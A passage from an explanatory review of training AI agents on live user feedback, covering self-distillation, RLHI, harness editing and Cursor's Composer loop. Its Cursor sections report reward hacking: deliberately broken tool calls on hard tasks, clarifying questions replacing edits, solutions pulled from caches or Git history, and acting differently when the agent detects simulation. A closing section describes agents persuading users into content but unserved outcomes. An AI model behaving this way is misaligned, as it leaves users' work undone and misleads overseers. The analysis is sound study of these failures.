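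*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) keeps a set of hypotheses about each user. The teacher and student are copies of the same model, and both see the hypotheses, but only the teacher sees the user's next message. The student can then learn to avoid suggesting cheese when the hypotheses include that the user is vegan, without learning to avoid it for everyone.

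### What self-distillation achieved on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on WildFeedback, a set of about 20,000 conversations that earlier researchers had selected from WildChat for signs of feedback. Around 6,000 had no follow-up message. The remaining 14,000 gave about 50,000 interactions, each with a history, an answer and a follow-up. The team trained four small models on these interactions and compared each with its original version.

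| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

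AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use an LLM judge to compare answers, IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. All four models improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval. The one clear regression was on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, where Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The paper calls this 13% drop mild, but the score was already low, and Qwen3-4B had gained the most on AlpacaEval. The models that Liu and colleagues trained on complaints similarly did better on short questions and worse on hard ones.

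The quality of the conversations mattered too. WildFeedback keeps only about 3% of WildChat. Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead reduced its AlpacaEval gain from 2.6 points to 1.4 and its score on the hard prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. An operator who trains on everything customers write should expect results closer to these.

Copying better answers from the logs does not explain the gains, since ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B on the same answers cut its AlpacaEval score roughly in half, to 18.9.

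The experiment trained each model once, on fixed logs, with no live users. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in those logs, so the users were complaining about other models' mistakes. The logs were therefore not *on-policy data*, which is data produced by the version of the agent being updated. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the update. A deployed loop would avoid that bias, but its updates would also change which complaints it receives next. This experiment could not test that effect.

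### Does self-distillation raise the user's reward?

The paper also offers a theoretical reason why self-distillation should serve users. It supposes that each user has a latent reward, r(x, y), which nobody can observe, and makes two assumptions that it describes as idealised. One is that users tend to choose the reply that brings them the most reward:

p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o))

The other is that a model that has seen the reply behaves like a Bayesian reasoner updating its beliefs about the answer:

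π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y)

If both hold, and r(x, y) is the average of r(x, y, o) over the user's possible replies, the log-ratio for a whole answer has the following average:

E[ log π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

Z(x, y) is the average of exp(r(x, y, o)) over the user's possible replies o, weighted by how likely each one is before we know which answer the user received. The paper concludes that self-distillation can be interpreted as implicitly maximising the user's reward.

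But Z depends on the answer, so an answer can have a higher r without having a higher r − log Z. Suppose the invented support agent is equally likely to give a good or a bad answer, and the customer either thanks it or complains. After the good answer, thanking is worth 2 to her and complaining is worth 0. After the bad one, thanking is worth −3 and complaining is worth −1. She then has an 88% chance of thanking the agent for the good answer and the same chance of complaining about the bad one. Her average reward is 1.76 for the good answer and −1.24 for the bad one, but the average log-ratio is 0.33 for both, so the signal would not push the model toward the good answer.

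The Bayesian assumption also conflicts with the "YES or NO" example. A user is more likely to say "I said YES or NO only" after a wordy answer than after a bare "YES". A Bayesian would therefore infer from the complaint that the answer was probably wordy, and would *raise* the probability of the extra words. Self-distillation works in the example because the model instead treats the complaint as an instruction for a second attempt. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence for the method than the proposition is.

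Kleine Buening and colleagues ran a repeated loop, but with simulated users. Qwen3-8B played a user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, and they used its replies to update Qwen3-4B. The updated model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200. In another run, they reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its behaviour. A third run introduced three compatible preferences in turn over 1,500 interactions, and the model learned the later ones without losing the earlier ones.

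These runs show that the method can follow a moving preference. But the same model played the user and judged the results, using the same description of what the user wanted for both roles. The proxy and the target, as defined in the first section, were therefore almost the same, which a production loop cannot count on. According to the paper, the method also cannot distinguish honest users from those trying to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

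### The form of the correction matters

If a model learns by comparing two versions of itself, as in self-distillation, the result depends on what the better-informed version is given. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 282 mathematics problems in three ways. They used either a right-or-wrong reward alone, self-distillation with a worked solution from a stronger model, or self-distillation with a critique that copied the model's correct steps word for word and changed only the wrong ones. On 30 test problems, average accuracy was 19.7% with the reward, 30.6% with the worked solution and 35.8% with the critique.

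The worked solution did worse because it differed from the model's own reasoning even where that reasoning was correct, so the comparison penalised good steps only for their wording. The critique concentrated the penalty near the error. Noting that a step was correct without repeating it also led to a penalty on that step.

The exact gaps are uncertain, since the test set was tiny and Kara and Ersoy reported each method's best checkpoint on that same set. The critic also had the reference solutions, so the experiment relied on ground truth. The mechanism still matters for customer feedback. A short correction such as "the refund period is 30 days" leaves most of the old answer's wording unchanged. But a customer who pastes in the shop's whole policy page may cause the method to penalise every sentence the agent had phrased differently, including the true ones.

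### Combining scores and corrections

Almost every turn can receive a score, but only some replies contain a correction. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore use both in OpenClaw-RL. When the judge finds a useful correction in the user's reply, it condenses the correction into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the prompt and compares the model's token probabilities with and without it, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the raw reply. The total loss is a weighted sum:

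L = w_RL · L_score + w_hint · L_hint

Both weights are 1 by default. A turn without a usable correction still contributes its score.

Poor hints can destabilise training because they may lead the model to predict tokens it would almost never have written. The system generates several hints and picks the one that least changes the model's four most likely tokens at each position. It also limits how much a hint can affect any one token. In a test with Qwen3-32B, adapting took about 12.5 sessions when hints were chosen this way. It took 16.1 with randomly chosen hints, no better than the 15.8 with scores alone.

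The main experiment used three simulated users, all played by Qwen3-32B, who gave the agent tasks based on school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework that did not look AI-written, which meant no bold text, numbered lists or boxed answers. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens. A teacher wanted warm comments with phrases such as "well done!". The first message in each session did not mention these preferences. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to satisfy the user three times in a row, and averaged the counts over five trials.

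| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memories, no training) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memories, no training) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining scores and hints worked better than either alone. The 10.3-session figure applies only when the three users shared a model. When each user had their own, training took 15.0 sessions, almost the same as storing notes about the user and leaving the model unchanged. Wang, Chen and colleagues suspect that the three preferences are related, so learning one helps with the others. A shared model also receives feedback from three people, which alone may explain the difference.

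This loop was repeated, with a training step after every 16 samples, but it had no live users and a narrow measure of success. The teaching assistant's test measured only the length of a grading comment, so an agent that wrote long but wrong comments would have passed. An operator can conclude that the loop quickly learns visible features of style, but not that it learns to handle refunds correctly.

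Data from real shoppers would be a more realistic and demanding test. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) draws its feedback from deployed agents and similarly combines what shoppers did with corrections they wrote during the conversation. Live data alone do not show what happens when training is repeated, because they may be used for only a single round.

### Rewritten answers and rewards for particular users

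An operator can also have the model write a better answer and train on the difference, rather than adjust the existing answer as the preceding methods do. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed this approach at Meta in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* and called it Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). They had GPT-4o classify the user messages in over a million WildChat conversations. About 26.5% were further attempts at a request that included some feedback, and only 1.25% were praise. The useful feedback therefore mostly expressed dissatisfaction, which a rewritten answer can try to resolve.

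In the first version of RLHI, the model reads the user's follow-up and revises its earlier answer. This produces a pair, with the rewrite y⁺ preferred to the original y⁻. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which maximises

log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] )

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, β controls the strength of the preference and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression grows when the model favours the rewrite over the original by more than the frozen copy does. Both probabilities also depend on the conversation and on a *persona*, a short summary of the user's tastes taken from their past conversations.

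The second version works even when the user never replied. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores each one for a user with that persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the training pair. The persona matters because users want different things. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 59.8% seemed to prefer expert-level answers and 24.1% beginner-level ones. Pooling their feedback would favour the larger group. But the reward model's scores are only estimates of what the user would like, so this version has the weaknesses of using a judge in place of users.

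Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with both versions and had OpenAI's o3 compare the resulting models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones for 100 users. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won overall when it also received the user's persona.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3 |
| Rewrites made without seeing the feedback | 47.3 |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 54.9 |
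| Rewards that ignore the persona | 48.4 |
| Rewards based on the persona | 52.5 |

Feedback and personas helped, but much of the improvement came from retraining that used neither. On AlpacaEval, which isn't tailored to particular users, rewrites guided by feedback scored 35.2 and rewrites from scratch scored 34.7. Rewards with and without personas scored 77.9 and 77.0. In a small human study, ten people preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. This supports the claim that training improved the model, but it doesn't show that user feedback was responsible, because the comparison was with an untrained model.

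Filtering was even more important than the feedback. The team used reward models to discard poor data, including any rewrite that scored below the original. In an ablation test, rewriting raised the win rate by 23.4 points with the filter and by only 2.5 without it. The filtering reward model determined which user feedback reached the agent, and it may have the same blind spots that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in LLM judges.

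To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced the assistant's answers with new ones from Llama. This further limits the data, because a follow-up such as "you forgot the dates" now comes after an answer that the user never saw and that may include the dates.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLHI raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users pointed out which step of a solution was wrong, using correctness labels that people had already provided. A customer's complaint in production would not come with such labels. None of these experiments ran RLHI on live users, and the training conversations were fixed in advance. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from an online loop, which they recommend as future work but have not tested.

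### Changing the harness instead of the model

An operator who rents a model from another company usually cannot retrain it, but can still edit the harness. Alexa's daily list of rewrites was an early example, and it ran in a loop on live users. The memory systems in the OpenClaw-RL comparison also edit the harness, by storing notes such as "this user dislikes numbered lists" and adding them to later prompts. Such edits take effect at once, and engineers can read and remove them, but each note makes the prompt longer.

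Storing a complaint is easier than turning it into a good edit. The customer who asked about headphones showed that the agent failed, but not whether it needs a clearer prompt, a better search tool or a check on the product category. *HARNESS²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for generating and testing edits without correctness labels. The system keeps the model frozen and can edit eight parts of the harness: the system prompt, guardrails, memory, skills, tool guidance, scripts, subagents and a plugin that runs between the model and its tools.

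The method first runs the task with the current harness. An editor model, by default Claude Opus 4.8, reads the record of that run and *proposes* two edits. One addresses a general weakness, such as failing to check finished work, and the other the particular field, such as how to read a budget file. The system then *probes* each edit by rerunning the task with it and comparing the behaviour with the first run. Finally, the editor *composes* a new harness by merging the edits, revising them, choosing one or rejecting both, and the system runs the task with the result. A library keeps the adopted harness and any lessons that the comparisons support. The next task starts from the original harness, but the editor can consult the library.

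In one example, an agent had to prepare a work document from several files. It never reconciled the figures across the files or reopened its output to check it. The editor added a list of inputs to trace, a script for checking the finished files, and instructions for reconciling schedules and budgets. The benchmark score rose from 43.1 to 77.8.

Xu and colleagues found that one round of edits improved both Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5 on three professional benchmarks. GLM-5 made the largest gains on the office benchmark, from 64.2 to 75.7, and on the legal benchmark, from 59.6% to 71.4% of criteria passed. The largest gain on the benchmark of longer professional jobs was 4.5 points. Improvement did not require a stronger editor, since all five models that edited their own harness improved on every benchmark with two rounds' worth of exploration.

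Testing the edits was essential, because even plausible edits written by a strong model can do harm. When the editor changed the harness without trial runs or a library, Gemini's coding score fell from 73.4 to 63.2. An operator who lets a model rewrite the support agent's prompt after every bad week, without testing the changes first, also risks making the agent worse.

HARNESS² uses no user reactions and was tested on benchmarks, not with live users. The benchmark scores measured the results but did not guide the edits, so the editor had to infer from the runs themselves whether a change had helped. Xu and colleagues caution that chance variation and biases shared between models limit this evidence.

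An operator could combine the two approaches, using complaints to choose which failures to investigate and trial runs to check whether an edit changes the relevant behaviour. The support agent would need a test copy of the order system, because the basic method runs each task four times and an agent connected to real accounts might issue four refunds. The operator would then need a release test to decide whether an edit that worked on one order should apply to all of them.

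### When users choose the training data

An operator may create a reward without intending to. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its agent each month on sessions that ended without a complaint. It uses no judge or reward model, and the engineers may think of this as cleaning the data. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that such filtering amounts to reinforcement learning.

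The proof is short. Give each of N answers a reward R_i of 1 if it passes the filter and 0 if it does not. The REINFORCE update is then

(1/N) · Σ R_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x_i)

Discarded answers contribute zero, which leaves a sum over the N₊ answers that passed. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers follows the same sum but divides it by N₊ instead of N, so the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. This also holds for answers from older versions of the model if they are given suitable weights.

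In the invented shop, the hidden reward is 1 when the customer doesn't complain. With the complaint rates from the previous section, 7,840 of the 8,000 successful sessions pass the filter each week, along with 1,400 of the 2,000 failures. The filter only lowers the share of failures from 20% of all sessions to 15% of the training data, so each round teaches the agent to repeat many failures that customers didn't complain about.

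Public chatbots may undergo a similar process on a larger scale. People publish the answers they like, and developers later train new models on those pages. Corrêa and colleagues point out that nobody designs the resulting reward, so it could conflict with a model's safety training, and any bias in which answers people publish could accumulate with each generation of models.

Their experiment repeated the cycle on three kinds of planning puzzle. Qwen3-4B attempted 1,000 tasks of each kind, a program discarded every invalid plan, and the researchers trained the next generation on the valid ones, including those from earlier generations. If a task had several valid plans, they kept the shortest. After five generations, the model solved 196% more tasks in Blocksworld and Sokoban, where it rearranges blocks or pushes boxes, and 401% more in Rovers, where it directs robots on Mars. Later generations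 also found longer plans than the original model did.

For Blocksworld, the team ran a comparison without the filter.

| Generation | Tasks solved with filtering | Tasks solved without filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 109.6 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 132.0 | 82.0 |
| 3 | 148.6 | 84.3 |
| 4 | 142.0 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 154.0 | 79.3 |

The unfiltered loop still improved at first, perhaps because the model became better at the required format, but it soon levelled off. The filtered loop did almost twice as well by the fifth generation, despite training on only 356 examples rather than 4,017.

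This loop was repeated, but it had no live users. Instead, a program checked whether each plan worked, which supplied the ground truth that a shop lacks. The researchers also measured progress on the same tasks that produced the training data. Even with a perfect filter, the gains slowed after the third generation, when the model was solving about 150 of the 1,000 Blocksworld tasks. All the tasks were solvable, but we can't tell from the slowdown whether the model had reached its own limit or the loop had stalled below it.

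## How missing feedback and reward rules mislead the loop

Most of the experiments in the previous section used old logs or simulated users. Cursor runs its loop on real users of its code editor. Its engineers have described two occasions when the loop trained the agent to avoid bad scores instead of doing better work, both times because of what the reward left out.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its own coding agent. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the person who directs the agent and judges its work is much harder to simulate. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on the reactions of real users, a method it calls real-time reinforcement learning.

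Each cycle begins in the editor, where Cursor records how users respond to the current version of its model, Composer. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day.

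This speed keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains why that matters for Cursor's earlier loop, which trained its autocomplete model, Tab. Tab uses the same kind of update as REINFORCE, which is exact only for actions sampled from the model being updated. After a single update, the logged actions come from an older model. If an update made Composer ask questions in 30% of sessions instead of 10%, the old logs would contain too few questions, and none put to users who were tired of being asked. Cursor therefore deploys the new model quickly and collects fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab.

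Jackson and colleagues add that the reward is noisy even with on-policy data, so each update needs a large batch. Stale data would also make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

A short cycle has a drawback too, because the reward can only include reactions that arrive in time. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a bug surfaces a week later, Cursor may already have updated the model 33 more times.

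### What Cursor published

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are all improvements, but Jackson and colleagues give no baselines, sample sizes, test duration or margins of error, and they do not publish the reward formula. It is also unclear whether the figures are relative changes or percentage points. If users had kept 60% of edits before, the new share would be 61.4% if the change is relative, or 62.3% if it is in percentage points.

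Later accounts from Cursor give more detail about the method but no new results for the live loop. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response and updates the model every few hours. He declined to describe the reward. He also called live training inefficient because processors sit idle while the system waits for new data.

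### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the tool call was invalid. Composer started to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the behaviour does not require intention. Training makes low-scoring actions less likely. Since the probabilities of all actions add up to one, other actions become more likely, including those that never get a score, such as broken calls.

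Suppose a successful task earns +1 and a failed one earns −1. At a 30% chance of success, the average value of an attempt is

0.3 × (+1) + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

If a discarded example gets a reward of 0, the broken call scores higher than the attempt. More generally, an attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so the broken call scores higher whenever p is below 50%.

The effect on a whole batch can be large. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 coding tasks, 600 are easy (90% success) and 400 are hard (30% success). An agent that attempts them all solves 660 and gets an average reward of 0.32. If it breaks its tool calls on the hard tasks, it solves only 540, but its average reward on the remaining examples rises to 0.80.

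Scoring a discarded example as 0 is a simplification. It makes no difference with the plain REINFORCE update from the previous section, because a reward of 0 contributes nothing. But practical systems usually subtract an expected reward first. If that expectation is 0.32, an example scored 0 counts as below average and training discourages it, whereas a discarded example avoids this mild penalty. Training then favors the broken call whenever the chance of success is below 66%, rather than below 50%. As hard tasks disappear from the data, the average reward rises, and moderately difficult tasks begin to fall below it. Estimating the expected reward separately for each task would largely avoid this problem. Cursor has not said how it handles this in the live loop.

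The same reasoning gives a general threshold. If success earns a, failure costs b and avoiding the attempt earns s, the attempt pays when

p > (b + s) / (a + b)

| Rule | Success | Failure | No attempt | An attempt pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tab, in Jain's example | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| Composer, simplified, before the fix | +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Composer, simplified, after the fix | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |

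A reward of zero for doing nothing can be sensible. Cursor chose it for Tab because an unwanted suggestion distracts the programmer, while a missing one does little harm. With a similar but more complicated reward, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose by 28%. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly stopped showing suggestions that nobody wanted. Composer's users, however, have asked for a task to be done, and a broken call leaves it undone.

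Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples, but this may not be enough in long sessions. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (Cursor, May 2026) notes that one failed call among hundreds barely changes the reward for the whole session. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added self-distillation at the point of the error, using a hint such as a list of the available tools.

### Questions that replaced edits

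The second problem was that Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. It learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues explain that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to avoid risky edits never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. They don't describe the quirk or the new rule.

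One possible rule would subtract a penalty for asking a question and then add the reward for whatever happens next. Suppose that the penalty for interrupting the user is 0.2 and that the answer raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%. Asking then has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, compared with −0.4 for an immediate attempt. If the request is already clear and the agent has a 90% chance of success, the expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for asking and 0.8 for making the edit straight away. The agent would do best to ask in the first case and edit in the second.

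Cursor also tests this behaviour separately from the reward. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one evaluation of how the model handles ambiguous requests and another of whether it edits code when the user only wanted an answer. In a later talk, AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson mentioned evaluations of when the agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust a user who has already decided. He added that users' preferences differ, so no single rate of questions would suit everyone.

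The question-asking episode also makes the A/B results harder to interpret. In the batch of 1,000 invented tasks, suppose that users keep every successful edit and revert every failed one. An agent that always edits has 66% of its edits kept. An agent that asks questions on the 400 hard tasks and never attempts them has 90% kept, although it completes fewer tasks. It would probably also respond faster, since asking a question takes less time than editing several files. Jackson and colleagues do not report how often each version made an edit in the A/B tests, or whether they ran those tests before or after fixing the reward. The published gains may well be real, but without the edit rates, readers cannot rule out that they came from asking questions instead of attempting hard tasks.

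### When customers stop complaining

In Cursor's loop, Composer's own behaviour determined which tasks received a score. Any rule for handling the missing scores then rewards or punishes the agent for something other than its work. If feedback had gone missing at random, the operator would only have had less data, and the remaining reactions would still have represented the rest.

Counting silence as rejection doesn't solve this. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an outside reproduction of the Tab loop, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer reads a long suggestion for twelve seconds and then accepts it, it is still counted as rejected. The rule therefore favours short suggestions that people can judge quickly. RLinf had too few real users to test this, and used an LLM judge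 in their place.

In the invented support agent example, the shop uses the opposite rule and counts every session without a complaint as a success. Suppose an update makes the agent sound more confident but leaves its ability unchanged. Customers are more likely to accept a firm "your order isn't eligible", so feedback propensity after failures drops from 30% to 15%. If we ignore detector errors, the weekly figures change as follows.

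| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Complaints from failures | 600 | 300 |
| Complaints from successes | 160 | 160 |
| Sessions without a complaint (R) | 92.4% | 95.4% |
| Problems solved (U) | 80% | 80% |

R rises by three percentage points, but no customer is better off. To raise R as much by solving problems, the agent would have to fix about 1,070 of its 2,000 weekly failures, since each fix removes only 0.28 expected complaints (0.30 − 0.02). The new tone could also hide a decline, because failures could more than double, to about 4,300 a week, before complaints returned to their old level of 760.

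The halved propensity is an assumption, and a real change in tone might reduce it by less. But a loop is likely to find such changes if they exist. Style was quick to learn in the OpenClaw-RL experiments, whereas solving another thousand refund problems may require better tools or a better model.

### Giving rare reactions more weight

Search engines have a similar problem, because users can't click on results they never look at. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel offered a solution in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, known as *inverse-propensity weighting*. In their simplest model, a user clicks on a result if they look at it and find it relevant. If a fraction p of users look at a given position, the chance of a click there is

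P(click) = p × P(relevant)

If users look at a result with probability p, counting each click on it as 1/p clicks corrects for the users who never looked, so the average weighted count equals the result's relevance. For example, if one user in ten looks at the eighth position, each click there counts as ten. The method requires no assumption about results that nobody clicked on.

For the support agent, each complaint after a failure would count as 1/0.30, or about 3.3 failures, so the 600 complaints correctly represent 2,000 failures. After the change in tone, each complaint should count as 1/0.15, or about 6.7 failures, and the 300 complaints again represent 2,000. If the operator kept using the old weight, the estimate would be 1,000, and the agent would seem to have halved its failures.

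The operator also has to remove the complaints that come from successful sessions. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, discusses a version of the method that does this for clicks. In the shop's case it assumes

complaint rate = α × failure rate + β

where β is the complaint rate after successes (0.02) and α is the extra chance of a complaint after a failure (0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28). Solving for the failure rate gives (0.076 − 0.02) / 0.28, which is 20%, as it should be.

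This method depends on knowing the propensities, which *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) calls the key prerequisite. Joachims and his co-authors estimated them with a small randomised experiment. For randomly chosen searches, they moved a result from a lower position to the top. The result was equally relevant in both places, so any difference in clicks came from its position. Such experiments make some users' results worse and, according to *Estimating Position Bias*, need a lot of traffic.

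The shop could run a comparable experiment by randomly assigning each customer the old tone or the confident one and keeping the answers the same. If 10,000 sessions in the old tone drew 760 complaints and 10,000 in the confident tone drew 460, the operator would know that tone affects complaints, assuming it doesn't change whether the customer's problem gets solved.

But the experiment would reveal only the ratio between the two propensities. Complaints from failures would drop from 600 to 300 if propensity fell from 30% to 15% with 2,000 failures, or from 60% to 30% with 1,000. A search engine can use ratios because it only needs to put results in the right order. To estimate U, the shop needs the actual propensity, which means finding failures that customers did not report. It could run an *audit*, a review of randomly sampled sessions by judges who see neither the customer's reaction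 nor the agent's version. In 500 sessions, they might find 100 failures, 30 of which had led to complaints, for an estimated propensity of 30%. Because the audit also measures the failure rate, the weights would mainly be useful for training on complaints between audits.

### Where the weights fail

In search, the effect of a result's position is stable, so engineers can measure it once and use that measurement for some time. But an update to an agent can change both its answers and how customers react to them, so the propensities estimated for one version may be wrong for the next. If the shop kept using the values of α and β from before the change in tone, it would estimate a failure rate of 9.3% when the true rate was still 20%. An operator who updates every five hours would have to re-estimate the propensities several times a day.

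Weights cannot recover failures that never produce a reaction, since any weight multiplied by zero complaints is zero. This is why the proof in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* requires a propensity above zero for every relevant result. Suppose 500 of the shop's 2,000 failures are refunds a few dollars short, which no customer ever checks. The other 1,500 lead to complaints 40% of the time, so there are still 600 complaints and the average propensity is still 30%. If the operator counts each complaint as 1/0.40 failures, the estimate is 1,500, which omits the short refunds. If the operator uses the 30% average instead, the estimate is the correct total of 2,000, but all the weight goes to failures that customers noticed. Training on these weighted complaints would give the loop no signal to correct the short refunds.

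Very small propensities also make updates unstable. If only one in a hundred customers who experience some kind of failure complains about it, each complaint counts as 100 failures, and a few chance complaints can dominate an update. Engineers commonly limit this by *clipping*, which raises any propensity below a chosen floor to that floor. With a 5% floor, each complaint would count as only 20 failures, which makes the estimate steadier but far too low. Oosterhuis finds it surprising that so many papers stress that their estimators are unbiased and then use clipped, biased versions in their experiments.

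The propensities must also depend only on information the operator can observe. A log records the position of a search result, but not what a customer knew about the shop's returns policy. Customers who do not know the policy are easier to misinform and less likely to object, so a weight based on the average customer would undercount their failures.

Oosterhuis proves a further limit, which applies even if the operator knows exactly how customers behave. This kind of correction can be unbiased only if the chance of a reaction is a straight-line function of the quantity being estimated, as in the formula with α and β. Real behaviour may not fit this condition. For example, if some customers complain only after two bad answers in a row, their chance of complaining depends on the square of the failure rate, and no choice of α and β will correct the estimate for every kind of request.

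### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in a live loop, since the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects and scores its data. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack points Cursor to a flaw it can fix.

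Some of Cursor's later experience supports this. In synthetic tasks where Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a deleted feature, it once recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover Python cache and once decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Robinson says that agents in training for a later model searched a project's Git history for the solution and looked for published answers online. These shortcuts exist because someone has already solved the task and hidden the answer, which is not the case when a developer wants a new feature. Cassano also told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in it. This would matter less if the training happened in real use.

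But the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both of Composer's live hacks it did not, even with real users present. People whose tasks ended in broken tool calls had reason to be unhappy, but Cursor's rule discarded those sessions before they could affect training. Engineers found the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring the system. Jackson and colleagues do not mention complaints from users, although some users were presumably annoyed. A user's objection can correct the loop only if the reward includes it or an engineer looks for it.

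Users also have to notice the failure. A developer will see that the agent has deleted the wrong file or the program no longer starts. The same developer may keep code with a security hole for months, and Cursor's measure of kept edits would count it as a success. In SWE-chat, commits that kept more of the agent's lines also had more vulnerabilities. The shop's short refunds are the same kind of failure. Users expose cheating when they can see the result, react to it before the next update, and have their reaction counted. Otherwise, they may say nothing or even approve of an answer that harms them.

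Dissatisfied users can also leave altogether. Cassano said that Cursor could not train a model from scratch on live feedback, because people would not use a bad model and so would give no feedback on it. The same can happen on a smaller scale after any update. If the developers with the hardest projects switch to another tool, the loop no longer receives their complaints, and the average reaction of those who stay may improve.

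Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should help with failures that show up when someone runs the finished program. But a larger change also contains more code that nobody reads, so failures that users can't see may become more common.

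## When users approve of answers that do not serve them

When a user thanks the agent for an answer that failed them, the loop trains the agent to repeat the failure. This does more damage than a failure no one complains about, which gives the loop no information.

Users can approve of an answer that doesn't benefit them for three reasons. First, they may be unable to check the work, as when a customer thanks the hypothetical support agent for a refund it never issued. Second, the harm may come later, as when the agent assures her that a replacement charger fits her laptop and she discovers that it doesn't when it arrives. Third, the agent may change what she believes or wants. If it convinces her that a faulty kettle isn't worth returning, she leaves content but without the refund the shop owed her, and nothing afterwards will prompt her to revise her opinion.

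These cases need different remedies. Checking the shop's payment records reveals the false refund, and waiting a few days reveals the wrong charger. Neither helps with the kettle, because the customer's own judgment has changed.

### A loop trained on simulated approval

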